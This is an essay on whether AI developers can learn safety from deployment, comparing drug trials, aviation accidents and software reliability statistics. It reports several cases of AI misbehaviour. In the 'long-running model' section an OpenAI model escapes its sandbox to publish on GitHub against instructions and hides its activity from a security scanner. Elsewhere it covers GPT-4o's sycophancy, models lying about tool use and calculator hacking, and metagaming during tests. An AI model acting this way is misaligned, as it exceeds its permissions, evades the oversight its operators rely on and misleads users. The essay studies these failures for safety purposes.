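Telescopes may also make the problem look easier than it is, because the owner of a bad telescope notices that the picture is blurred. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) also compares cryptography before its modern theory to alchemy. Messages sent with a broken cipher still arrive, and their senders may never learn that someone else is reading them, so years of satisfied use would be poor evidence that a cipher was secure.

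### Medicines and proof before sale

Drug regulators generally don't let a company sell a drug first and fix its safety problems later. In The Hill's *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (2023), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi asked readers to imagine a company saying that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to handle its new drug's known safety problems. He wrote that nobody would take this seriously, and asked why we should accept it from OpenAI. Before approval, a drug company must test its product on informed volunteers in controlled trials. After approval, further trials test for effects in a larger population over a longer time.

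Drug trials don't require a theory of how the drug works. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the drug and who receives something else, so a large difference in how the two groups fare is probably due to the drug. Regulators require a controlled experiment before a drug is sold, instead of only watching what happens to customers afterwards.

Use still reveals things that trials miss. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a one-in-four chance of including at least one case. Trials may also leave out the people whom a drug harms. In 1961 doctors linked thalidomide, a sedative, to severe birth defects in children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. Manufacturers took it off the market, which prevented further cases, although biologists needed about another fifty years to explain how the drug causes the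 defects. Withdrawal corrected the problem before anyone understood it, but too late for thousands of children. Withdrawing a drug is also easier than repairing one, because it doesn't require separating the harmful property from the rest of the drug.

The usual reply to the drug analogy is that AI has no equivalent of a clinical endpoint, the outcome that researchers choose in advance to measure in a trial, such as whether patients are alive after five years. A given drug is taken for a few known conditions, but people use a chatbot to fix code, draft a will or talk about a divorce, so a regulator could not judge its safety from any single measurement. Some of the harm also falls on people outside the trial. A study of volunteers who use a model to write emails would not record the harm to a stranger who receives a phishing message.

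This reply works against a single approval for everything a model might do, but much less well against approval for a particular use. If a company sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression, researchers can measure depression with the questionnaires they already use to test drugs. They can also choose an endpoint for a particular danger. For instance, they could give some novices a model and others only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. The model would have to stay unchanged during the test, or the results would apply to a version that no longer existed.

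Developers do find and fix faults through gradual release, so Mizrahi goes too far when he says that it "does nothing" about known problems. His own account of medicine describes a gradual release, from volunteers to patients to long-term follow-up. Unlike in OpenAI's version, the volunteers have agreed to take part, the experiment has a comparison group, and the company has to make its case before general sale. A developer could adopt some of these practices without waiting for a theory of neural networks.

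### When learning from accidents worked

The Comet inquiry is close to the best that learning from accidents can do, and it had advantages that AI developers can't count on.

The harm was bounded because each crash killed only the people aboard, and BOAC stopped all Comet flights as soon as it heard about the Naples crash. AI meets this condition for most everyday failures of a model that its developer can switch off, but not when the model's weights have been published or when it helps someone with a pathogen that spreads. Leveson had the same worry about computers controlling dangerous systems, where even a few accidents might be disastrous.

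An outside body also investigated the Comet crashes. The committee that cleared the aircraft to fly again consisted of the airline, the manufacturer and the board that had certified it, but the Farnborough laboratory that found the cause had neither built nor sold it. Independence wasn't the only reason Farnborough succeeded, because it also had a second crash to compare and far more wreckage. Leveson notes in *Safeware* that nobody ever officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so her account had to draw on lawsuits, government records and letters. AI only partly meets this condition. Outsiders examine some incidents, but the developer usually holds the logs, and AI has no established counterpart to Farnborough.

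The government published the Comet inquiry's report, so other manufacturers could read what it found. Hansard's *HC Deb 16 February 1955 vol 537 cc388-92* (1955) records the minister presenting the findings to Parliament. The FAA says the whole industry learned from the Comet how pressurised cabins fatigue. Knowledge is of little use if it doesn't reach the right people, as NASA found with the Mars Polar Lander. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017) explains that engineers knew the lander's touchdown sensors gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The best guess is that the software mistook this signal for a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. AI companies share some of what they learn from incidents, but they largely choose what to include, so AI meets this condition in part as well.

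Stable design is the condition that AI meets least well. Investigators could learn about the Comet crashes by testing another Comet in a water tank, because it was the same type and aluminium alloy cracks under repeated loads in any aircraft. When a design changes, a good record can mislead. Ariane 5 exploded because of errors in guidance software that its builders had reused from an earlier rocket, Ariane 4. A released model stays the same as long as its developer doesn't change the weights, and the developer can rerun a failure on it as often as necessary. But the repair may involve more training, which changes the model, and the next model may be trained in a different way. Unlike metal in a test tank, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

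## How developers learn from a model in use

Investigators of the Comet airliner crashes had to recover much of their evidence from the seabed. An AI developer can record what a model does, and can usually switch the model off while looking for the fault. But the record improves safety only when someone uses it to change the model or the software around it. That takes several steps, and a failure at any of them can keep the developer from learning from the record.

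### From one deleted file to a safer assistant

Suppose a company has built an assistant that works with the files on a person's computer. When someone asks it to tidy a folder, it occasionally deletes a file they wanted to keep.

The company starts with limited access, giving the assistant to two hundred of its own engineers so that any damage stays small. But engineers keep backups and phrase their requests carefully, so they may never run into a problem that a novice would meet in the first week.

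The company logs the assistant's use, but it can't tell from the log that a deleted file was the only copy of somebody's dissertation. When the company later sells the assistant to businesses, some contracts will forbid it to keep the customer's data, so it will have hardly any log of how those customers use the assistant.

Someone then has to detect the unwanted deletions. Users report some of them, but a person who misses a file three months later may well blame themselves instead of reporting it. The company can also run a classifier, a program that sorts the logged sessions into suspicious and ordinary ones. But it has to pick out a few unwanted deletions among thousands of wanted ones, and the commands for both look the same.

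Human reviewers have time to read only a small share of the sessions that the classifier flags, and privacy rules may stop them from opening the files involved. They will also disagree about whether a user might have wanted to keep a file with a name like draft_old_2.

The team now looks for the cause. Perhaps the assistant lost track of an instruction from an hour earlier, or training rewarded it for leaving very few files behind. The log may look the same either way, as with the chatbot that claimed to have searched the web. A team in a hurry will be tempted to skip the diagnosis.

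Even without one, the team can recreate the situation with dummy files, run the assistant through it a few hundred times and measure how often it deletes files it shouldn't. But if the new test resembles the original incident too closely, the assistant may learn to leave dissertations alone and still delete other important files, such as tax returns, while scoring very well on the test.

Developers may fix the problem with more training or with a safeguard, such as requiring the assistant to ask before it deletes anything. Either fix may leave the underlying cause in place. If a filter blocks the delete command, the assistant may overwrite the file with an empty one instead. People who see the same confirmation box twenty times a day stop reading it.

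Checking the repair takes many runs. If the old assistant deleted a wanted file in one run out of 50, it would complete ten runs without a mistake about 82% of the time, so ten clean runs after the repair are weak evidence that it worked. The team also has to repeat its older tests, since retraining can make something else worse.

Finally the company gives the assistant to more people, who have different computers and habits, and the process starts again. By now someone has promised the waiting customers a date, and anyone who wants another week of testing has to argue with that person.

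### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI went through most of these steps in 2026 with a model for long-running tasks that it was using only internally. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published that July, describes what happened. About two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, they stopped and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way out.

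In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its entry. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

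In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model found a way to hide what the scanner was looking for. It described this openly in both its comments to the user and its reasoning. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable alone, so controls that judge one action at a time may allow the whole sequence.

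OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into tests. It had also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. After it trained the model to remember them better, the model stayed within its instructions for longer. OpenAI then built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it when the model seems to be getting round a restriction. The user reviews what happened and lets the work continue if it was a false alarm.

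OpenAI checked these changes by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious circumvention.

This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions there were, how many went wrong or what share of the misbehaviour the monitor caught. It also concedes that the model won't always misbehave in the same way when a session is replayed. The severity ratings are debatable too. One action the safeguards missed was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, but it timed out before doing any harm. The low rating is understandable because the model was apparently trying to clear a jam in its own work, but someone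 who judged the command by what it could have done might have rated it higher.

Nearly everything known about the case comes from OpenAI. The exception is the GitHub entry, which outsiders could see. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This harmed nobody, but it shows that a company can do little to take back something a model has published.

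OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that deployment reveals what tests miss. Its examples support a narrower conclusion, because the GitHub entry happened during an internal evaluation rather than an employee's ordinary work, and the private solutions were also on an evaluation's servers. The earlier tests seem to have been too short. OpenAI could have given the model a task lasting many hours, put an obstacle in its way and watched it in a sandbox with no connection to the real internet. Internal use may still have been the quickest way for OpenAI to discover that it needed such a test.

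### Deciding what counts as a failure

Engineers verify a product by checking it against a requirement. For example, a lift cable fails if it snaps below its rated load. Nobody has written a comparable requirement for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list everything it must and must not do. A developer can therefore collect a lot of evidence and still not know whether it shows a problem.

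OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. But to enforce a written principle, a developer has to turn it into a test and decide what score is bad enough to stop a launch. OpenAI's launch process had no such test for sycophancy in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

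In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that one change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

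Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the update's behaviour. The results of its offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions and no users, generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reaction, and later said this had been the wrong call.

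Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, since some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, citing an investigation by the *New York Times*, says that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it because people in the A/B test came back more often. If so, people at OpenAI had recognised the failure before launch. Either account supports the programmer Simon Willison's (2025) view that the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the testers' judgement.

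The A/B test also had a weakness that more users would not have fixed. It measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had trained the update partly to earn those ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on that measure.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

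Four days was a fast response, but the first signs of trouble came before the update. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received many puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The version that OpenAI restored in April also dated from March, and The Decoder reports that it too had sycophancy problems. The rollback therefore reversed the sudden increase in sycophancy but left the older problem in place. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes the newspaper's conclusion that OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening". This may be partly because people who feel deeply understood rarely press the thumbs-down button.

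OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, try some models on volunteers first, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

OpenAI could almost certainly have found the sycophancy without releasing the update. A tester can describe a foolish plan to the model and see whether it praises the plan. The company could also have replayed old conversations with the new version, as Williams and colleagues later did with other models. OpenAI says it learned from the episode how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. It could have learned this from the conversations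 people were already having with the older version, but not from any laboratory test.

### Studying conversations that nobody may read

To notice that kind of change in time, a developer has to know what millions of people are talking about without letting its staff read their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

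Clio has Claude read each conversation in a sample and answer a question about it, such as what task the person wanted help with, while leaving out private details. Software then turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups the answers into clusters. It drops any cluster that comes from too few conversations or people. Claude writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes any clusters that still contain private information. The analyst sees the clusters, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones, but never the conversations.

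The team tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics were known in advance. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer can afford to repeat it often.

The method works well for finding patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation and removed them. Anthropic turns off some of the privacy protections for this kind of work, so that a few authorised staff can look at small clusters and trace them to accounts.

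Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its existing safety classifiers. They often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation, and they flagged people's CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful. A tester might have thought of trying translations before release, but would probably not have thought of trying monster statistics. Anthropic treated another Claude model's ratings as correct when identifying these mistakes, so they are really disagreements between two automated systems.

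Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and that, because it looks for patterns across many conversations, it will miss a single case of extreme misuse. They also note that its data covers only what people say to Claude, not what they do afterwards.

Anthropic (2026) now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and has begun letting outsiders use it. In a pilot in spring 2026, research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used it to study their own questions across roughly 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves.

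Findings like this depend on Claude's reading of each conversation, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how that reading can be wrong. If researchers ask what problem occurred in each conversation and don't allow the answer "none", Claude will find a problem every time. The cluster titles also tend to describe behaviour too negatively, so merely agreeing with a user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic had checked the tool's accuracy only on the topics of conversations, not on judgements about how Claude behaved or how the user felt. It advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is.

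That is a problem for a safety team, because it most wants to measure behaviour and harm. The privacy rules make this harder, since nobody can check a doubtful category against the conversations behind it. Anthropic had the outside researchers practise on WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models, where they could make that check. But people in WildChat use AI more casually, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on the real data. The privacy protections seem to have worked. Specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results, without success.

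The pilot also left out business customers and everyone who uses Claude through other companies' software. For now, outsiders mostly see what developers decide to show them. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, says there is "no independent source to corroborate" the companies' usage reports. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that tries to provide such a source by analysing real conversations.

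### What misuse reports have found

People who deliberately misuse a model try to avoid detection, so developers employ investigators to look for them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Few of the published cases involve an unforeseen crime, and the surprises have been more about who was responsible and how they fitted AI into their work. OpenAI found that criminals were adding AI to methods they already used, and that a growing number of them were using several models for one job.

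Some users revealed activity beyond their own misuse of the model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same person had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI concluded from these reports that there was a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

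Investigators have also changed their view of how much an attacker's technical skill matters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) reported that a criminal with only basic coding skills was selling ransomware, which is software that locks victims' files until they pay. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that technical skill no longer separated high-risk actors from low-risk ones, but that orchestration did. Orchestration is roughly how well an actor gets AI to run the different parts of an attack together. Anthropic updated its classifiers accordingly.

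Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a case where a safeguard worked but still gave a misleading picture. A classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated anyway, partly because the research was planned for a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform hid its users' locations and sent their requests through a service that kept no data. Its developers had also written software that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

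Claude had written much of that software because the developers presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. It banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days.

Someone who looked only at the blocked requests would have concluded that the danger had passed. Users can move between models, so each developer sees only part of what they do, and the companies have to share what they find. Anthropic found one operation only after a tip from OpenAI. In that operation, a single person was producing Kenyan political posts in batches of 50.

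These reports partly address Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about how little developers publish, but they can't show how much misuse goes undetected. Anthropic selected its 2026 cases because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical. The analysis of 832 accounts describes people who got caught, and those who didn't may work differently. Investigators also often can't tell how much harm was done outside their own platform. For example, they know that a man in Bangladesh used Claude to make up at least 300 news stories, but they found no evidence that the stories reached a wider audience.

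A laboratory could have measured many of the abilities behind these cases before release. A trial comparing novices with and without the model on a simulated attack would have shown the developer that amateurs might soon do the work of experts. But no test of Claude could have found the platform that rerouted requests Claude refused, because nobody had a reason to build it until Claude started refusing them.

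## How much a record of use can prove

Ten clean runs after a repair are little evidence that the repair worked if the old assistant would have had ten clean runs 82% of the time. A developer can use the same arithmetic to work out how much a million clean runs can prove, and how many it would take to rule out a rare disaster.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model has the same probability p of failing each time someone uses it, and that one use has no bearing on the next. It gets through a single use with probability 1 − p, and through n uses in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. To find the largest p that is still plausible, set the probability of the clean record to 5%:

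(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none of them has a certain side effect, the side effect could still affect one patient in 1,000.

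Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. If they had checked one reply in each and found no case of a particular failure, dividing 3 by 1.3 million would give an upper bound of about 2.3 failures per million replies. A service that writes a billion replies a day could still produce about 2,300 failures a day within that bound. The billion is an assumption, but a reasonable one: *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day.

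The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or zero. The bound excludes only higher rates, which would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. If the failure had occurred once in the sample, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n.

A busy service builds up uses without a failure quickly, but it also has more chances to fail. Suppose a developer wants to show that, at its present level of traffic, a certain kind of disaster would happen less than once in ten years on average. By the rule of three, it needs thirty years without one. The amount of traffic cancels out, so this holds whether a chatbot answers a thousand messages a day or a billion.

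### Aircraft computers and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this limit decades ago. A commonly quoted requirement for airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Such a strict requirement seems reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

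Littlewood and Strigini concluded that someone with no prior opinion about a program, after watching it run for some time without failing, should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for example, it is as likely as not to fail within the next 1,000. To justify even odds of a billion hours without a failure, an observer would first have to watch the program run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

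Fixing faults as they are found helps, but less and less as testing goes on. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from testing a command and control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers find the most frequent faults first, and once they have fixed those, the rest hardly ever appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and it seems that only another long period without failure can give confidence that it hasn't.

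In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers with one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would wait 114 years.

They also found an exception. The wait falls to 16 days if a program receives only one input a month in service and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second. A chatbot has some of this advantage, because its developer can generate millions of replies in parallel. But Butler and Finelli add that testers also have to check whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

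Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. The death rate for human drivers in the United States was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock found that some demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish safety before the cars go on sale.

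None of this means the aircraft or the cars are unsafe. People can reasonably be more confident than the record alone allows if they have other grounds, such as a simple design or a small change to a proven one. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this but insisted that such prior beliefs "must, of course, have a scientific foundation", and they doubted that software engineers had one. Developers of language models are in a worse position, because a large neural network isn't a simple design and they can't check it by reading through the weights.

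A company's past success is a weaker substitute than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its projects so far. Someone who began with no opinion about the method should give it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding next time. A company that had released eight models without a disaster could therefore claim 90% for the ninth. This is probably too low for a chatbot, because hardly anyone starts with no idea whether one will cause a disaster. But the formula also gives the company too much credit by treating the ninth model as the same sort of thing as the other eight.

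### Why language models strain the assumptions

The rule of three depends on each use being an independent test. But all copies of a language model have the same weights, so a wording that gets past one copy will usually get past the rest. If someone posts such a wording on a forum, a failure that nobody saw in a hundred million conversations could happen fifty thousand times in a weekend. Similarly, a million requests for help with much the same school essay are not a million independent tests.

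The rule also assumes that people will keep using the model as they did while the developer was counting. Littlewood and Strigini warned that software can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to use its reliability at one site to predict its reliability at another. With a chatbot, conditions can change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of misbehaviour and found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes in users' behaviour may not explain all of that variation, because OpenAI also changed the system prompt and other settings during those weeks.

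Developers also replace models quickly. Williams and colleagues' sample of GPT-5.1 traffic begins on 12 November 2025, and their sample for its successor, GPT-5.2, begins on 11 December. By the arithmetic above, a month without failures supports only the claim that a failure should happen less than about once every ten days. To claim more, the developer has to argue that the old model's record also applies to the new one. Littlewood and Strigini could not find a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, and without one it is hard to know how much of the old record to count.

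Finally, the 3/n upper bound after a clean record assumes that graders recognise every failure. If they catch only a fraction s of failures, the bound rises to 3/(sn). In the earlier example, catching half would raise it from 2.3 to 4.6 per million. If graders miss one kind of failure entirely, a clean record of any length puts no limit on how often that kind occurs.

Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking, itself a language model, as their grader. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Likewise, the grader may well miss a false statement that was too subtle for the model that wrote it to detect.

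### Replaying conversations before release

Deployment Simulation gives a developer something like a record of use before anyone has used a new model. Williams and colleagues randomly sample real conversations with an older model and have the new model rewrite the last reply. Random sampling matters because most safety tests use prompts chosen for their difficulty, and the failure rate on those prompts isn't the rate that users will meet.

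The 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5 and three successors between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them from GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content (such as hateful replies) or the handling of vulnerable users (such as encouraging someone to depend on the chatbot). The other nine were mostly forms of misalignment, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

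For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions before looking at the results. They registered the first ones on 6 March 2026, before the release, and revised ones from an improved simulation on 20 April, some weeks after it. They first looked at the real rates the next day. So they did not fit the predictions to the outcome, but they made some of the final ones after the release. They made the forecasts for the two earlier launches, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, entirely in retrospect.

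The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
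| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools roughly tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. A developer who saw that forecast before release could have delayed the launch or added a safeguard. Calculator hacking, or passing off arithmetic as a web search, also roughly tripled, but the simulation predicted a sharp fall, and its estimate was 21 times too low. Before release, the developer would have had no obvious way to tell which forecast to believe.

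Across all the launches, the typical error was much smaller, with a median of 1.5-fold, according to OpenAI. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or a little under 7. Forecast and real rates also correlated strongly, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less informative than it sounds, because real rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000. When categories differ that much, repeating the previous figures would also give a strong correlation.

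### What the forecasts had to beat

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover only nine of the harmful-content categories. Over three launches, the real rate in one of those categories changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports this result as 92% against 54%, without mentioning how few cases there were.

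Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. Those prompts drew no unsafe reply from any of the models, so they could not indicate a direction. That is a real weakness in a test, but it is different from indicating the wrong direction. A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change by 1.5-fold, so the result across all 27 cases matters too. The simulation got 20 of those right and the difficult prompts 16, which is a much smaller advantage.

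The hardest baseline to beat was the assumption that rates would not change. The team had registered the hypothesis that its GPT-5.4 forecasts would be more accurate than reusing GPT-5.2's real rates. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average, and the test gave a p-value of 0.66, where support required a value below 0.05. The March predictions and the revised April ones had failed the same test.

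The average depended heavily on three categories. The simulation beat the old figures on lying about tools but lost that advantage on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking then put it behind on average. Many of the other rates had hardly changed, so the old figures were hard to improve on. Among the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was closer in 8. This favours the simulation, since a forecast is most useful when something is about to change, though the number of categories is small.

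The team also traced the errors by changing one thing at a time. They had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations, so that the users' messages were right and only the simulated surroundings could be wrong. The largest errors remained. With faithful surroundings, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects that its software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, and says it has since dealt with this. That is encouraging for the method, but they found the fault by comparing forecasts with real traffic, and a different mismatch could distort the next forecast in the same way.

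### New kinds of misbehaviour

Counting works only for kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already described, so the team ran an automated audit over the replies to look for new ones. The team says the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real traffic.

Williams and colleagues calculated how rare a new behaviour would have to be to escape their audit of the 700,000 conversations. They assumed that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour. To keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%, they had to set the threshold at 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample on average, so it would be very unlikely to appear fewer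 than ten times.

The rule of three would give a limit of about one in 230,000 for a sample of that size. The audit's limit is nearly seven times weaker, mostly because a misbehaviour has to appear more than once for the audit to catch it. At a billion replies a day, a new misbehaviour could occur more than 28,000 times daily and stay below that limit. Even this limit assumes that the audit never misses a misbehaviour that occurs ten times in the sample. The only evidence for that is that the audit would have found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

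### Does the model notice the replay?

GPT-5.2 apparently can't tell a replayed conversation from a real one. If it could, the replay might fail as a test. When it had to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.12% of the replayed conversations and 5.38% of the real ones as tests. Most of the real conversations it mislabelled seem to have come from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

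The team also counted metagaming, its term for any reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the work. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones. In the conventional tests, the rate ranged from 0.84% on a set of technical questions to 76% on tests for reward hacking. A second model rated, from 0 to 100, how much this reasoning influenced what GPT-5.2 did next. The average was about 73 for the reward-hacking tests and less than 0.1 for real traffic. The reasoning therefore seems to have influenced the model's behaviour in those tests, which makes them a poor guide to how it behaves with users.

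In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that it had begun. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that contain an older model's replies, and it might detect that those replies are unlike its own.

### Whose conversations count

The main study covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. It leaves out people who don't allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, OpenAI's staff, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files. It also leaves out OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and everyone who reaches the models through other companies' software. A model is most likely to have access to a company's files or servers in those settings, so a low rate in the study is weak evidence about what happens there.

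Replaying that kind of work is harder, because a coding session may involve hundreds of commands that read or change something outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, the team had another model simulate the result of each command. At first, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past results, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

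Outsiders mostly can't get developers' logs, so the team also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. The forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would show less of a given kind of misbehaviour, compared with 50% for random guessing. With this data the method gives only a rough guide, but an auditor could apply it to models from several companies.

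### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

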